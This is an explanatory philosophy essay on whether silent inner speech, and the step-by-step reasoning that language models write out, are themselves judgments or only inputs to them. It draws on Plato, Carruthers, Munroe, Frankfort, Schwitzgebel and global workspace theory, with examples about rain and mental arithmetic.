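# Are inner speech and written reasoning steps judgments, or only inputs to judgment?

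## Inner speech, judgment and the written reasoning of language models

Inner speech is silent speech to oneself in a natural language such as English, and people usually experience it as a voice in the head. Philosophers disagree about how it relates to judgment, the mental event in which a thinker settles whether something is true. A similar question arises about language models, which often write out their reasoning in steps before they answer.

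When someone looks up at a dark sky and says silently, "It will rain today," that sentence may be the judgment itself. Or the person may have already judged, without words, that it would rain, and the sentence only reports this. Or the person may still be undecided, and hearing the sentence in their head helps them reach a judgment just afterward. The person may well be unable to tell which of these happened.

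A reasoning trace is the text that a language model writes before its final answer. For example, a model asked for 17 × 24 might write "17 × 20 = 340", then "17 × 4 = 68", then add the two and answer 408. The model produces the trace one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and reads it back as it continues. The line about 340 can be read in the same three ways as the sentence about rain. Writing it may have been the model's act of judging that 17 × 20 is 340, a report of a result that the network had already reached internally, or a piece of text that helped to produce a later result. Whether language models judge anything at all is a separate question, which this example leaves open.

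### What inner speech is

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inner Speech* (2023) offers a definition that aims to be neutral between theories: inner speech is a mental phenomenon that is "keyed to a natural language" and often available to introspection, which gives people a way of knowing about their own inner speech that nobody else has. Inner speech is keyed to a language if it occurs in that language, as spoken words do, or represents words of that language, as an audio recording does, or both. Any language that people learn counts, including American Sign Language, but an innate code for thinking, such as the "Mentalese" proposed by the philosopher Jerry Fodor, does not.

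The distinction marked by "either ... or" in that definition is important. A mental image of a duck represents a duck but is not a duck. If a silent "It will rain today" is likewise only an image of an English sentence, it is not obvious that anyone has stated anything about the weather. The definition leaves open whether inner speech is only an image of speech, and whether it is a form of speech, a form of thought, both, or neither.

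The three main views of how inner speech relates to thought correspond to the three readings of the rain case. The first is that inner speech expresses thoughts. In the psychologist Willem Levelt's influential account of speaking, the speaker starts with a "message" that has a conceptual structure but no words yet, then finds a sentence for it. On this view, the thought about rain comes first and the silent sentence puts it into English. José Luis Bermúdez adds that producing the sentence can sharpen the thought, so the thought need not be complete when the sentence begins. The second view is that inner speech facilitates thought. People silently recite a string of digits to keep it in working memory, and they use silent words to direct their attention or to plan. The third view, held by some philosophers, is that at least some inner speech is thought. Christopher Gauker goes furthest, holding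 that all conceptual thought takes place in inner speech, by which he means sentences of a natural language in the brain rather than the imagined sound that often accompanies them.

One can accept more than one of these views at once, and the claim that some silent utterances are judgments is fairly modest. It allows for judgments made without inner speech and for inner speech that isn't judgment. The psychologists Russell Hurlburt and Christopher Heavey have collected reports that bear on the first possibility. As Langland-Hassan and Vicente (2018) describe the method in *Inner Speech*, participants carry a device that beeps at random intervals, note what they were experiencing just before the beep, and later go over the notes with an interviewer. Hurlburt and Heavey take some of the reports as evidence that people can think a definite thought with no awareness of words, images or any other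 symbols. Introspective reports are debatable evidence, but if these are even roughly right, some thinking happens without inner speech. As for the second possibility, someone who silently repeats a phone number until they find a pen isn't judging anything by doing so.

### What a judgment is

Judgment here means deciding what is the case, as opposed to deciding what to do. Ball's *Judgment* illustrates it with a scene from William Golding's *Lord of the Flies*. Ralph, who is being hunted, glimpses a painted figure in the undergrowth and judges that it is Bill. His judgment is an event that happens at a particular point in the chase, and he reverses it a moment later.

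One way to define a judgment is by its causal role, meaning its typical causes and effects. Let p be any claim, such as that it will rain today. A judgment that p settles for the thinker whether p is true. It starts or renews the belief that p, and the thinker can then use p in inference and action without reasoning further about whether it is true.

Someone who has judged that it will rain stops checking the sky to find out. If a colleague asks hours later, the person still answers "rain". The person also takes an umbrella and concludes that the picnic is off, without reconsidering whether it will rain. They may well need to reason about other things, such as where the umbrella is or whom to call about the picnic, since the definition excludes only more reasoning about whether p.

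The literature supports the parts of this definition. Weatherson (2024) argues in *Belief* that to believe something is, roughly, to take it to be settled, which fits the idea that the event at the start of a belief closes a question. The definition includes "or renews" because people often judge what they already believe. Ball sketches a view on which judgment is the activation of belief, so that a judgment sometimes forms a belief and sometimes reaffirms an old one. Other philosophers define judgment by its aim. Quassim Cassam (2011), following Nishi Shah and David Velleman, holds in *Knowing What You Believe* that to judge that p is to affirm that p with the aim of getting its truth or falsity right. The two kinds of definition will usually pick out the same events, but a definition by causal role has a practical advantage here because we can apply it to a language model without first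 deciding whether the model has aims.

The words alone cannot show that a person has made a judgment. "It will rain today" can run through someone's head, or they can say it aloud, without their judging that it will rain, and several such cases are easy to confuse with judging.

Belief is a standing state, whereas a judgment is a passing event in which a person affirms something or takes it to be true. A woman who went to bed expecting rain still believes while asleep that it will rain, but she is not judging anything. Schwitzgebel (2008), in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, notes that English grammar reflects this difference. One can say that Armando is guessing that New York City may not exist in 200 years, but hardly that he "is believing" it.

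To suppose p is to take p as a starting point to see what follows, without taking p to be true. A match organizer thinks, "Suppose it rains; then we shall need the indoor hall." She draws a conclusion from the supposition but doesn't cancel anything, because she has not settled whether it will rain. In *The Role of Judgment in Doxastic Agency*, Jenkins (2018) describes someone who judges one thing, supposes another, and infers a third from the two. So within one stretch of good reasoning, only some of the steps may be judgments.

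Guessing is closer to judgment. A quiz contestant who has no idea whether it rained in Lima on a certain date may say "yes" and sincerely want to be right. Ernest Sosa, whose account Ball sets out, therefore holds that a person who judges must be trying to answer competently and reliably as well as correctly, which the contestant is not doing.

A person can silently quote or rehearse a sentence without any commitment to it. A man recalls the radio forecaster's words, "It will rain today", while thinking that the forecaster is usually wrong. An actress silently rehearses the same line on her way to the theater. Assertion, by contrast, carries a public commitment but may be insincere. A neighbor says aloud that it will rain today, hoping to stop the barbecue next door, but privately judges that it will stay dry.

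The hardest case to classify is one Cassam takes from Stuart Hampshire. As a plane speeds up on the runway, a nervous passenger finds himself silently saying that it is going to crash. The words have the form of a plain statement, and he isn't quoting, rehearsing or supposing them for the sake of argument. Yet he knows he has no real evidence for a crash, and he can distance himself from the thought even as it keeps coming. Cassam counts the silent saying as thinking that the plane will crash, or something very close to it. But "thinking" here means having a passing thought, which falls short of judging. So a person can say something silently and in earnest without judging it to be true.

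A line in a reasoning trace raises the same difficulty, because identical text can have different roles. A model might write "17 × 20 = 340" as a copy of something in the user's question, as a claim to check, or as an assumption that it refutes in the next few lines.

### Judgment as silent statement

The idea that judging is a kind of saying goes back at least to Plato. In the *Theaetetus* (189e–190a), Socrates describes thinking as a conversation that the soul holds with itself, asking and answering questions, affirming and denying. When the soul reaches a decision and no longer wavers, Socrates calls the result its judgment, which he treats as a statement made silently to oneself instead of aloud to someone else. Langland-Hassan and Vicente place Plato at the start of the history of inner speech for this reason. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Judgment and belief in early modern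 philosophy* (2017) describes a related tradition, originating with Aristotle, in which judging is affirming or denying one thing of another. On this view, a person who affirms whiteness of snow judges that snow is white.

Peter Geach revived the comparison in his book *Mental Acts* (1957), where he models the concept of judging on the concept of saying. Because this is an analogy, it gives less support than it may seem to the view that inner speech is judgment. We can describe a judgment as we describe a statement, with a content that someone else could also state or deny, without assuming that any words went through the thinker's head.

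On Plato's version, the silent sentence in the rain case is the judgment, but only if the soul has stopped wavering. If the person says "It will rain today" and the next silent sentence is "Or will it?", the first sentence is part of the inner conversation and does not end it. So even on the oldest form of the view, silent words amount to a judgment because of their place in the thinker's deliberation, which is already quite close to a definition by causal role.

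It is also unclear what a statement to oneself could be. On John Searle's classic analysis, to assert p is, roughly, to undertake to a listener that p is true, without taking it for granted that the listener already knows this. It is hard to see how one person could be both speaker and listener. Sam Wilkinson avoids the problem by treating an assertion as an utterance that expresses a belief, which doesn't require a second person. But if the silent sentence expresses a belief, it is natural to think that the belief came first, and then the sentence looks more like a report of the belief than the judgment that began it. Defending Plato's answer therefore requires further argument.

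### Judging without believing

A judgment, as defined above, typically starts or renews a belief. Several philosophers think that some judgments do neither, and their cases show why the definition needs the word "typically".

Cassam discusses an example from Christopher Peacocke. A woman considers the evidence and judges, for excellent reasons, that undergraduate degrees from other countries are of the same standard as those from her own. Her hiring decisions and letters of recommendation make it clear that she does not believe this. On Cassam's account, judging is an act and believing is a disposition, and the act can fail to produce the disposition when something else, here prejudice, interferes.

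An obvious reply is that the woman never really judged it, or that she did believe it for a moment. Cassam thinks that similar replies are sometimes right. Shah and Velleman describe a traveler who concludes through reasoning that his plane will not crash but still believes that it will. Cassam suspects that this man doesn't believe it and is only afraid of a crash, or obsessed with the thought of one. He does not think the degrees case can be explained away as easily, because fear plays no part in it and the woman's decisions make sense only if she lacks the belief.

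The later version of Schwitzgebel's *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* opens with more cases of this kind. Juliet, a philosophy professor, has studied the evidence and sincerely judges that all races are equally intelligent. Yet in the classroom she is more surprised by a good comment from a black student than by one from a white student, and her grading shows the same bias. Ben reads an email saying that the bridge on his way to work is closed for a month and immediately realizes that he will have to take another road, but he drives toward the bridge the next morning and again the day after.

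Philosophers disagree widely about what such people believe. Aaron Zimmerman and Tamar Gendler hold that Juliet believes what she judges, and that something other than belief drives her contrary reactions. David Hunter holds the opposite view, that people in such cases believe what their reactions show. Darrell Rowbottom holds that the person shifts between the two beliefs, and Brie Gertler seems to allow both at once. Schwitzgebel rejects a yes-or-no answer because, on his account, believing something means having a whole cluster of dispositions to act, reason and feel, and a person can have only part of the cluster. He compares this to a computer that is stable except after a print job. Calling the computer simply stable or simply unstable would be misleading, and an accurate description would specify when it crashes.

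These cases are invented, so they don't show how often people's judgments differ from their beliefs, but they are easy to recognize. The dispute is over what Juliet believes, while her sincere judgment is taken as given. If she does judge, the lack of a full belief afterward cannot by itself show that no judgment took place, so the causal role of judgment has to be what judgments *typically* do.

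Juliet has settled the question of whether the races are equal, but habit keeps her judgment from governing her reactions. The argument over inner speech is about a different kind of case, in which an utterance can affect a person's actions only through further reasoning about whether it is true.

Jenkins proposes that when a judgment starts a belief, judging and coming to believe are a single event under two descriptions, much as a couple's getting married is their coming to be married. Many philosophers seem to assume instead that judging causes a separate belief. Jenkins objects that this misdescribes what it is like to make up one's mind. A person who deliberates about whether p wants to find out whether p, and takes the judgment to complete that task. If the judgment only caused a belief a moment later, the task would still be unfinished when the person judged.

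Matthew Boyle raised a dilemma for views like this. If the thinker believes p at the moment of judging, the belief seems to have been there already, and if not, the judgment cannot have been the forming of it. Jenkins answers with the example of a boss who says "You're fired". The employee is jobless when the boss says the words but was not jobless before. That seems a fair answer to Boyle, though Jenkins calls his worry about the causal view less than decisive. The definition of judgment can stay neutral, since "starts" applies whether judging causes the belief or is the forming of it. But if Jenkins is right, a silent "It will rain today" that gives rise to a new belief is the judgment only if saying it is itself the person's coming to believe that it will rain, and not just a cause of that belief.

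### Why causing the conclusion is not enough

Showing that the silent sentence in the rain case had an effect would not settle whether it was a judgment or only an input to one, since both judgments and their inputs have effects. Suppose the person would have left the umbrella at home without the sentence. Then the sentence was a cause of their taking it, but so were the dark clouds and perhaps the forecast on the radio, and the clouds were not judgments.

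Philosophers can agree that inner speech is essential to some reasoning and still disagree about whether it is thought. Wade Munroe, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia reviews, has an argument about mental arithmetic that fits the multiplication example. A person working out 17 × 24 in the head may have to keep repeating "three hundred and forty" while working out 17 × 4. On the model of working memory that Munroe adopts from the psychologist Alan Baddeley, the repetition preserves only the sound of the words, so the person has to interpret the sound as a number again before adding 68 to it. The calculation therefore depends on the silent words, but Munroe does not conclude from this that they are part of the reasoning. Keith Frankish also thinks that silent utterances can be critical to reaching a decision, but he counts them as parts of the thinking.

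In a language model too, later steps can depend on a written line without that line being a judgment. Suppose an experimenter changes "340" to "350" in the trace and the final answer changes from 408 to 418. This would be good evidence that the later steps depended on that line. But a schoolchild who miscopies 340 as 350 from a scrap of paper will also get 418, and the written figure is only an input to the child's judgment.

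Whether the words are a judgment could depend on how they produce their effects. If the silent sentence settles the question of rain, and the person reaches for the umbrella without thinking further about the weather, the sentence has done what a judgment does. If the person must first hear the sentence, understand it and accept it as true, the acceptance is the judgment, and the sentence helped prompt it. The philosopher Peter Carruthers believes that inner speech always works in this indirect way. In his interview with Ayan, *There Is No Such Thing as Conscious Thought*, he says that the silent words are conscious but judgments never are. For the language model, the corresponding question is what the network does between writing "17 × 20 = 340" and writing the next line, when it takes its own tokens as input.

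## The case that saying something silently can be judging it

In *Conscious thinking* (1998), Carruthers argued, as he had in a book two years earlier, that some silent sentences are part of human thinking and not just reports of it. This is nearly the opposite of his later view. He limited the claim to conscious propositional thoughts, which are those whose content a "that" clause can give, such as the thought that it will rain. He accepted that people also think unconsciously, and that they can think consciously in pictures, as when working out how to fit boxes into the trunk of a car. He claimed only that human minds happen to work this way, not that thought without language is inconceivable. A judgment is one kind of propositional thought, so if he was right, some silent sentences could be judgments.

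Edouard Machery argued in 2005 that although thinking often feels like talking, the feeling proves little about whether people think in sentences. That is a question about the vehicle of thought, the physical or computational item that carries a content, as ink carries a written sentence. Introspection may reveal that silent words occurred, but not which item in the brain carried the thought. When someone silently says "It will rain today", either those words or something unconscious that produced them may carry the thought about rain, and the experience could be the same in both cases. This objection undermines the most tempting argument that saying something silently can be judging it, but it doesn't show that the view is false. Machery himself accepts that people assert things in inner speech.

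### Carruthers' dilemma

Carruthers' own argument starts from the claim that a thought is conscious only if the thinker knows of it without inferring it from beliefs about her situation, her behavior or her other recent thoughts. On this view, if someone knows of her jealous thought only by working it out from how she has been treating a friend, the thought is not conscious.

Some thoughts come without inner speech. Carruthers cited experiments in which people interpret themselves without noticing, as evidence against the common belief that we know such thoughts directly. When asked to choose from a row of identical shirts, people tend to pick one on the right, and within seconds they say they chose it for its better quality or color. Other evidence comes from patients whose brain hemispheres no longer communicate after surgery. When an experimenter flashes "Walk!" to the right hemisphere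 alone, the patient may get up to leave and, when asked why, say that he is going to get a Coke. The left hemisphere, which produces his speech, had no access to the instruction, yet he seems to himself to be giving his reason in the ordinary way.

Carruthers admitted that people might interpret themselves in such cases and still know their wordless thoughts directly in other cases. He thought it simpler to suppose that they always interpret, since people cannot tell the two kinds of case apart by introspection. This step is open to doubt, because people in the shirt experiment were wrong about what caused their choice but may have been right about what they were thinking when they made it.

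Other thoughts do come with inner speech. Suppose the speech only expresses them, and someone silently says, "I just have time to get to the bank." Whatever part of the mind uses this sentence has to interpret "bank" as a place for money and not the side of a river, perhaps from the person's current goals or from the knowledge that there is no river nearby. It has no access to the original thought, or it would not need the sentence. The thinker therefore learns of the thought by interpreting words, much as a friend who heard them aloud would, so by Carruthers' condition the thought is not conscious.

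So either some thoughts consist partly of silent sentences, or nobody ever has a conscious propositional thought. In 1998 Carruthers found it "somewhat more reasonable" to keep conscious thought and accept that people do some of it in natural language. He conceded that conscious thought might be an illusion, and he later adopted that view. By 2009, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, he treated an inner utterance as the expression of a belief or judgment rather than the belief or judgment itself.

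One philosopher has drawn both conclusions from the dilemma, which shows how little it settles. Its premises imply only that silent sentences must function as judgments if people judge consciously. They give no evidence that silent sentences do function this way, so anyone more confident in the premises than in the existence of conscious judgment can deny that people judge consciously.

### How a sentence could do the work of a thought

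Carruthers also had to explain how a silent sentence could be a thought. His example is someone who silently says, "The world is getting warmer, so I must use less fuel", and then decides to walk to work. He saw that the decision could depend on the sentence even if the sentence only gave the person access to a separate thought. He therefore proposed that a silent sentence is the thought if it has that thought's distinctive causes and effects, and if no other event with the same or nearly the same content comes between the sentence and those effects. The sentence fails this test if the brain has to translate it into a wordless representation that the world is getting warmer, and that representation produces the decision.

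Carruthers described three ways in which a silent sentence might count as a judgment. First, unconscious thinking might use a wordless mental code, while some kinds of inference, which people learn in a natural language, work only on sentences of that language. Second, many human thoughts might use sentences of natural language, including unconscious thoughts, which would have no sound. Third, as Keith Frankish proposed, a person might decide to accept a silent sentence as a premise for later reasoning. To support the first possibility, Carruthers cited experiments by Dianne Berry and Donald Broadbent on tasks that people can solve only if they put what they are doing into words. But these experiments show only that the solution depends on the words, and by Carruthers's own account such dependence is not enough to make the sentence a judgment.

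A silent sentence has to be understood whether or not it is a thought. Carruthers argued that this doesn't put every silent sentence in the same position as the one about the bank, because the order of events can differ. If the sentence only expresses a thought, the thought already has its causal role before anyone interprets the words. If the sentence is the thought, interpretation comes first, and the sentence together with its meaning then produces the effects.

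His test is stricter in one respect than defining judgment as the event that settles a question. A sentence that had to be translated from English into a mental code would fail his test, but it could still settle whether the world is getting warmer as soon as the person understood it, because translating the sentence is not reasoning about the question. One could then ask whether the judgment was the sentence or its translation.

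### Silent speech as an act

More recent defenders of the view start from the fact that people use words to do things, such as assert, ask, promise or order. Philosophers call this aspect of an utterance its illocutionary force. Frankfort, in *A new argument for 'Thinking-as-Speaking'*, argues that silent speech often has such force too, and that some thoughts are acts of silently saying something. He builds on the work of Bart Geurts, who holds that someone who silently says "It's sunny today" thereby commits herself to acting accordingly, for instance by putting on sunscreen. Geurts adds, without arguing for it, that a statement to oneself may be a way of forming a belief, which is very close to saying that it may be a judgment.

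The speaker may already have had the thought, though, and only committed herself to it by putting it into words. Felicity Deamer denies this, partly because people often find out what they think by saying it. Frankfort agrees with her conclusion but points out that it does not follow from this reason, since people could also discover thoughts they already had by saying them. Jorba, in *Do we know what we think before saying it to ourselves?*, likewise separates the claim that we have no access to a ready-made thought before putting it into words from the claim that no such thought exists.

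In *Inner speech and the nature of conscious thought*, Frankfort (2024) argues from the content of what people say. What a speaker means combines the meaning of the words with their force, and the force influences which words the speaker chooses. Suppose someone has been silently working out when to leave for a meeting and settles on 10.30. If being late would be serious, he may say to himself, "I must leave the house at 10.30 at the absolute latest." If he is more relaxed, he may say, "Around 10.30 should be fine." These are different thoughts, and Frankfort holds that no earlier mental state had the full content of either, because the content came together only as the person spoke. Frankfort concludes that a thought of this kind is an action and compares it to other skilled actions, in which an intention guides the whole process.

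He considers the objection that saying only "10.30" would have worked just as well, so the intention to choose that time seems to contain everything the utterance means. He answers that saying only the number selects an option he had already put into words while deliberating and still held in short-term memory. One mental state represents the option and another represents the intention to select it, so no single state represents everything the utterance means.

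This establishes rather little about judgment. Even if no single earlier state contains everything, two together might. If the wording does add something, it may add only the degree of urgency, after the time has already been settled. Choosing when to leave is also a decision about what to do, not a judgment about what is true. Another of Frankfort's sample sentences, that leaving at 10.30 allows lots of time to spare, would be a judgment, but he might have reached it before he said it.

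Sam Wilkinson (2020), in *The Agentive Role of Inner Speech in Self-Knowledge*, points out that if Jane merely imagines asserting something, she typically hasn't asserted it, but if she asserts it in inner speech, she has. He supports the comparison with evidence that inner speech involves the systems for speaking. Electrical recordings show activity in the muscles of the face and throat during inner speech, and brain imaging by Xing Tian and David Poeppel distinguishes simulating one's own speech from imagining a voice one hears. Johanne Nedergaard's doctoral thesis also notes that inner speaking and inner hearing appear to have different neural bases. These findings suggest that silent speech is something people produce, but they don't distinguish asserting from reciting, since a person silently reciting a poem presumably uses the same systems.

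Wilkinson mainly aims to refute the claim that people learn their own attitudes by interpreting themselves. He imagines tasting a soup and saying, "It needs more salt", when he means pepper. If he doesn't notice the slip, he will assume that he said "pepper", so his belief about what he said does not come mainly from listening to himself. Wilkinson thinks people usually know what they are asserting because they are doing it knowingly, much as a man reading on the couch while his dough rises knows that he is making bread. Carruthers could reply that self-interpretation draws on context as well as sound, and that the context here includes the speaker's opinion of the soup.

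If Wilkinson is right, the 1998 dilemma can be avoided. A silent sentence could express a separate thought, which the thinker could know without self-interpretation. People would then have conscious thoughts even if no silent sentence ever was one. On Wilkinson's account, a sincere assertion expresses a belief that the speaker has, though she may not have known of it until she spoke. His account is therefore stronger as an objection to Carruthers' view of self-knowledge than as support for identifying silent utterances with judgments.

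Munroe, in *Inner Speech, Speech Acts, and the Metaphysics of Language*, doubts that silent utterances meet the usual requirements for speech acts. Philosophers generally assume that a speech act requires certain intentions, and acting intentionally arguably requires control over what one does. People control what they say aloud partly by using inner speech to plan it and correct it as they go, but they have no "inner-inner speech" for planning and correcting inner speech itself. Munroe admits that this argument is only a sketch. It is also open to the objection that people do many things intentionally without rehearsing them in words. And it is weaker against silent judgment than against silent assertion, because a person might still settle a question with a sentence they didn't intend to say.

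On Johannes Roessler's view, a person puzzling over a question can imagine asserting an answer, with the aim that the imagined assertion be true and relevant. If the answer is false, the act of imagining has failed, just as a real assertion would have. So even if a silent statement is only an imagined assertion, it can fail in some of the same ways as a real one. It also resembles judgment as Shah and Velleman define it, since it aims at truth. But a sincere guess has the same aim and can fail in the same way, so settling a question must involve more than the possibility of being wrong.

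### From indispensable words to judgments

Ray Jackendoff's view is the hardest to reconcile with the claim that saying something silently can be judging it. He holds that inner speech expresses thought but consists only of organized sounds, and that understanding those sounds is a separate, unconscious process. On his account, what people call a conscious thought has three components: a pronunciation, a feeling that it is meaningful, and the meaning itself. Only the first two are conscious. If he is right, silently saying "It will rain today" could not be a judgment about the weather, because the sounds alone are not about anything.

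Bermúdez, by contrast, thinks that silent words do have meanings and that producing them can sharpen a thought. But he also holds that the thought exists by the time the sentence expressing it is finished, so speaking contributes to the thought but is distinct from it.

Munroe argued that a person doing mental arithmetic has to interpret a silently repeated number again before using it. For example, a woman multiplying 27 by 9 in her head works out that 7 × 9 is 63, keeps the 3 and carries the 6. While she works out 2 × 9, she silently repeats "six" to remember it. When she reaches 18, she interprets the sound as the number six, adds it to get 24, and answers 243. If she forgets the sound or fails to interpret it, she cannot finish.

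But when she got 63, she had already judged that she should carry a 6, and repeating "six" only kept that result available. When she interprets the sound later, she doesn't reconsider whether 6 was the right number. So the need to interpret silent words doesn't by itself show that the thinker must make a new judgment before using them.

Munroe (2023), in *Thinking through talking to yourself*, goes further and argues that some silent utterances function as judgments. His account comes closest to what a defender of silent judgment needs, because he states it in terms of causal role. An utterance's role in working memory depends on processes that monitor and control the person's thinking. If the person experiences the utterance with enough certainty to pass their threshold for accepting it, it ends their inquiry and can lead them to act or to say the same thing aloud. In the dark sky case,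 someone who silently says "It will rain today" with enough certainty stops wondering and picks up an umbrella, while someone less certain says the same words and keeps looking at the clouds.

This explains how the same silent words can be a judgment on one occasion and a passing thought on another, as with the nervous passenger who keeps saying to himself that the plane will crash. A critic may say that the monitoring process really does the judging. Munroe can fairly answer that a feeling of certainty is not a second thought about rain. The feeling does not repeat the content of the sentence, so it does not come between the sentence and its effects in the way Carruthers' 1998 test rules out. Machery raised a harder problem, which is that the words and the certainty might both come from an unconscious thought that it will rain, and that thought might be what ends the inquiry.

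### People who reason with little language

Rosemary Varley and Michael Siegal (2000) tested S.A., a man with severe aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage. He had great difficulty understanding sentences and verbs, and on language tests he scored above chance only when he had to understand single nouns. But he did well on tests of causal reasoning and on false-belief tasks, which require recognizing that somebody else is mistaken. This is good evidence that some fairly complex reasoning survives the loss of most grammar, but it is a single case. Juliana Baldo and colleagues (2015) found a strong correlation between language impairment and poor reasoning in people with aphasia. Some patients report that they can say words in their heads that they cannot say aloud, so impaired speech does not prove that inner speech is gone.

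Other researchers temporarily interfere with inner speech in healthy people. Michael Emerson and Akira Miyake (2003) had participants alternate between arithmetic operations such as adding and subtracting. Switching slowed participants more when they had to repeat something irrelevant aloud than when they had to tap a foot. Nedergaard, Mikkel Wallentin and Gary Lupyan (2022) reviewed 101 studies that used verbal interference and concluded that inner speech probably helps with remembering things that are easy to name, reminding oneself what to do, and mental arithmetic. They found less evidence that it contributes to reasoning about fine visual detail or other people's minds.

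Nedergaard and Lupyan (2024), in *Not Everybody Has an Inner Voice*, compared 46 adults who reported little inner speech with 47 who reported a lot. The low group did worse at remembering words and at judging whether words rhyme. The two groups did not differ reliably in switching between tasks or in how much categories affected their perceptual judgments. The grouping relied on self-report, so some people in the low group may have had inner speech they didn't notice.

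These studies suggest that people can do much of their thinking without inner speech. That is evidence against Christopher Gauker's claim that all conceptual thought takes place in inner speech, but it isn't decisive, because inner speech in his sense need not involve imagined sound, and a questionnaire could miss it. The studies don't count against the claim that some silent utterances are judgments, since that claim allows people to judge without them. Interference studies can show that people use silent words for a task, but not that those words are judgments. If repeating syllables aloud makes arithmetic harder, people normally use silent words to do the arithmetic. But the woman who repeats "six" would struggle in the same way, and her "six" was not a judgment.

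## Why Carruthers holds that only sensory events are broadcast

Carruthers told Ayan that he came to regard conscious thought as an illusion by working out what follows from two leading theories of consciousness. Under the first, a mental state is conscious if the person knows of it without self-interpretation, roughly the condition he had used in 1998. The second is global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988 and the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene later developed with colleagues. In *The Illusion of Conscious Thought* (2017), Carruthers argues that passing thoughts such as judgments are unconscious under either theory. Global workspace theory is more relevant to the question about inner speech, because it concerns which mental events can affect many parts of the mind at once.

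According to global workspace theory, the mind contains many specialized systems, such as those for vision, hearing, memory, planning and speech, which mostly work separately. Their outputs compete, and the winner is globally broadcast, which means it becomes available at once to all the systems connected to the "workspace". A driver who hears a siren can wonder where it is, feel alarmed, decide to pull over, and tell a passenger about it, because the same sound reached the systems for reasoning, emotion, planning and report. Carruthers identifies the workspace with working memory, the limited store people use to keep a phone number in mind until they can write it down.

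Researchers test the theory by showing people the same images repeatedly and comparing trials on which they notice an image with trials on which they don't. Carruthers describes several such experiments in *2. The Global Workspace* on the Brains Blog. In some, a faint image appears briefly and is immediately followed by another, so that people are aware of the first only about half the time. In others, each eye receives a different picture, and people see one picture and then the other. When people don't notice an image, the brain activity it causes stays local. When they do notice it, the activity spreads widely, even if they only watch and make no response, so the wider activity isn't just preparation for answering. Attention is necessary for broadcasting but doesn't guarantee it, because some signals are too weak to reach the threshold even with attention.

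### One silent sentence, step by step

In *The Opacity of Mind* (2011), *The Centered Mind* (2015) and "The Causes and Contents of Inner Speech" (2018), Carruthers treats inner speech as the rehearsal of a speech action. Suppose someone looks up at a dark sky, and unconscious processes activate a plan to say "It will rain today." A judgment that it will rain may have prompted the plan, or the person may be trying out the sentence to see whether it seems right. The brain prepares motor commands for the lips, tongue and larynx, as it does for speech aloud, but suppresses them before the mouth moves.

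A copy of the commands still reaches a system that predicts how the speech will sound. When people talk aloud, they can catch slips by comparing this prediction with the sound they make. In inner speech there is no sound, and the person hears the prediction in their head. At first the prediction is one weak signal among many competing to enter the workspace. If attention turns to it, it becomes stronger and can win.

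The systems for understanding language process the predicted sound much as they would process another person's voice. They identify the words, work out what the sentence means and attach this meaning to the sound. What Carruthers calls the mindreading faculty attributes mental states to other people and, in his view, to oneself by the same means. It may add that the sentence expresses a judgment rather than, say, a supposition. The brain then broadcasts sound and meaning together. Carruthers holds that ordinary hearing works the same way. When a host says, "You are welcome in my home", the listener's brain attaches the meaning to the same representation as the accent and loudness of the voice.

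Once the silent sentence is in the workspace, the person can remember it, feel disappointed about the picnic, reason about what to do, or repeat the sentence to someone else. If a judgment prompted the sentence, that judgment had its effect at the planning stage and never entered the workspace.

The evidence for the first half of this sequence is fairly good, since recordings show activity in the speech muscles during inner speech. The comprehension step is easier to doubt, because the speech plan already had a meaning. That meaning might stay attached to the predicted sound, so the brain wouldn't need to work it out again.

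### What the premise rules out

Carruthers' premise is that the brain never broadcasts amodal attitudes. An attitude is a mental state such as a judgment, decision, intention or goal, and it is amodal if, unlike a visual image or an imagined sound, it isn't in the format of any sense. In his view, amodal attitudes can influence the mind as a whole only by causing sensory events, such as inner speech or mental images, which can enter the workspace. Concepts can enter it too, if the brain has bound them into a sensory event. The concept of rain, for example, can enter with the sound of the word "rain" or with an image of a wet street.

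Carruthers denies that any decision is available for report, emotion, memory and planning. A reader named Ken offered a good counterexample in the comments on *Who's in charge anyway?*, an Oxford University Press article in which Carruthers presents the view of *The Centered Mind*. Ken had decided one evening to post a comment. He told his wife about the decision, felt proud of it, remembered it the next day and took it into account in deciding to comment again, so it seemed to be available for all four. Carruthers answered that the decision had these effects indirectly. Ken might have said to himself, "I'll write something about that", and this silent sentence, not the decision, would have become available to the other systems.

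Nothing Ken noticed that evening could show which of them was right, because both descriptions fit his experience. The premise therefore needs other support.

Even if the brain broadcasts only sensory events, it doesn't follow that silent sentences are never judgments. The premise excludes amodal judgments from the workspace, but someone who thinks a silent "It will rain today" can itself be a judgment will say that this judgment is a sensory event and the brain broadcasts it like any other. To rule this out, Carruthers must also show that a sensory event cannot do what a judgment does.

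### Seeing a tomato and hearing a sentence

Peters (2014) points out in *Self-Knowledge and Consciousness of Attitudes* that Carruthers, in *The Opacity of Mind*, makes exceptions to his premise. Some desires and emotions tied to the present situation can enter the workspace, and so can judgments embedded in perception. The judgments are the exception that matters for inner speech. Someone who sees a round red object as a tomato has a visual experience with the concept of a tomato bound into it. They can pick the object up and slice it for a salad without reasoning about whether it is a tomato. The brain broadcasts the judgment that the object is a tomato as part of the visual experience.

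Seeing something *as* a tomato isn't always judging that it is one. A shopper who knows that the tomatoes in a window display are made of wax will still see them as tomatoes. But people usually have no reason to doubt what they see, and then the experience settles whether the thing is a tomato.

An inner utterance also enters the workspace with concepts attached, so hearing oneself say "It will rain today" and understanding it may involve a perceptual judgment of the kind the exception allows. But that judgment is about the sentence. The hearer judges that what they hear means that it will rain, just as the person at the salad bowl judges that what they see is a tomato. A radio listener can make the same judgment about a forecaster's words and still think the forecaster is wrong.

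Carruthers adds that people can hear themselves as judging or deciding something. If someone hears themselves as judging that it will rain, their perceptual judgment is that they have made that judgment. That perceptual judgment is about their own mind and could be false, so it isn't the judgment that it will rain either.

A defender of silent judgment could reply that people normally accept what they hear themselves say as soon as they understand it. Hearing the sentence would then lead directly to treating rain as settled, much as seeing the tomato leads directly to slicing it. Carruthers' exception neither supports nor rules out this reply, because the reply depends on what happens after the sentence enters the workspace.

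The exception also assumes that one mental state can carry both a sound and a meaning. Langland-Hassan denies this in *Inner Speech and Metacognition*, but he agrees with Carruthers that inner speech represents the sounds of words. People remember the similar-sounding letters B D T G C P less accurately than F K Y W R Q, although nobody has asked them to attend to the sounds. In an experiment by Alan Baddeley, people correctly recalled lists of similar-sounding words, such as "man cat cap map can", about 10 percent of the time, compared with about 80 percent for lists of words that sounded different.

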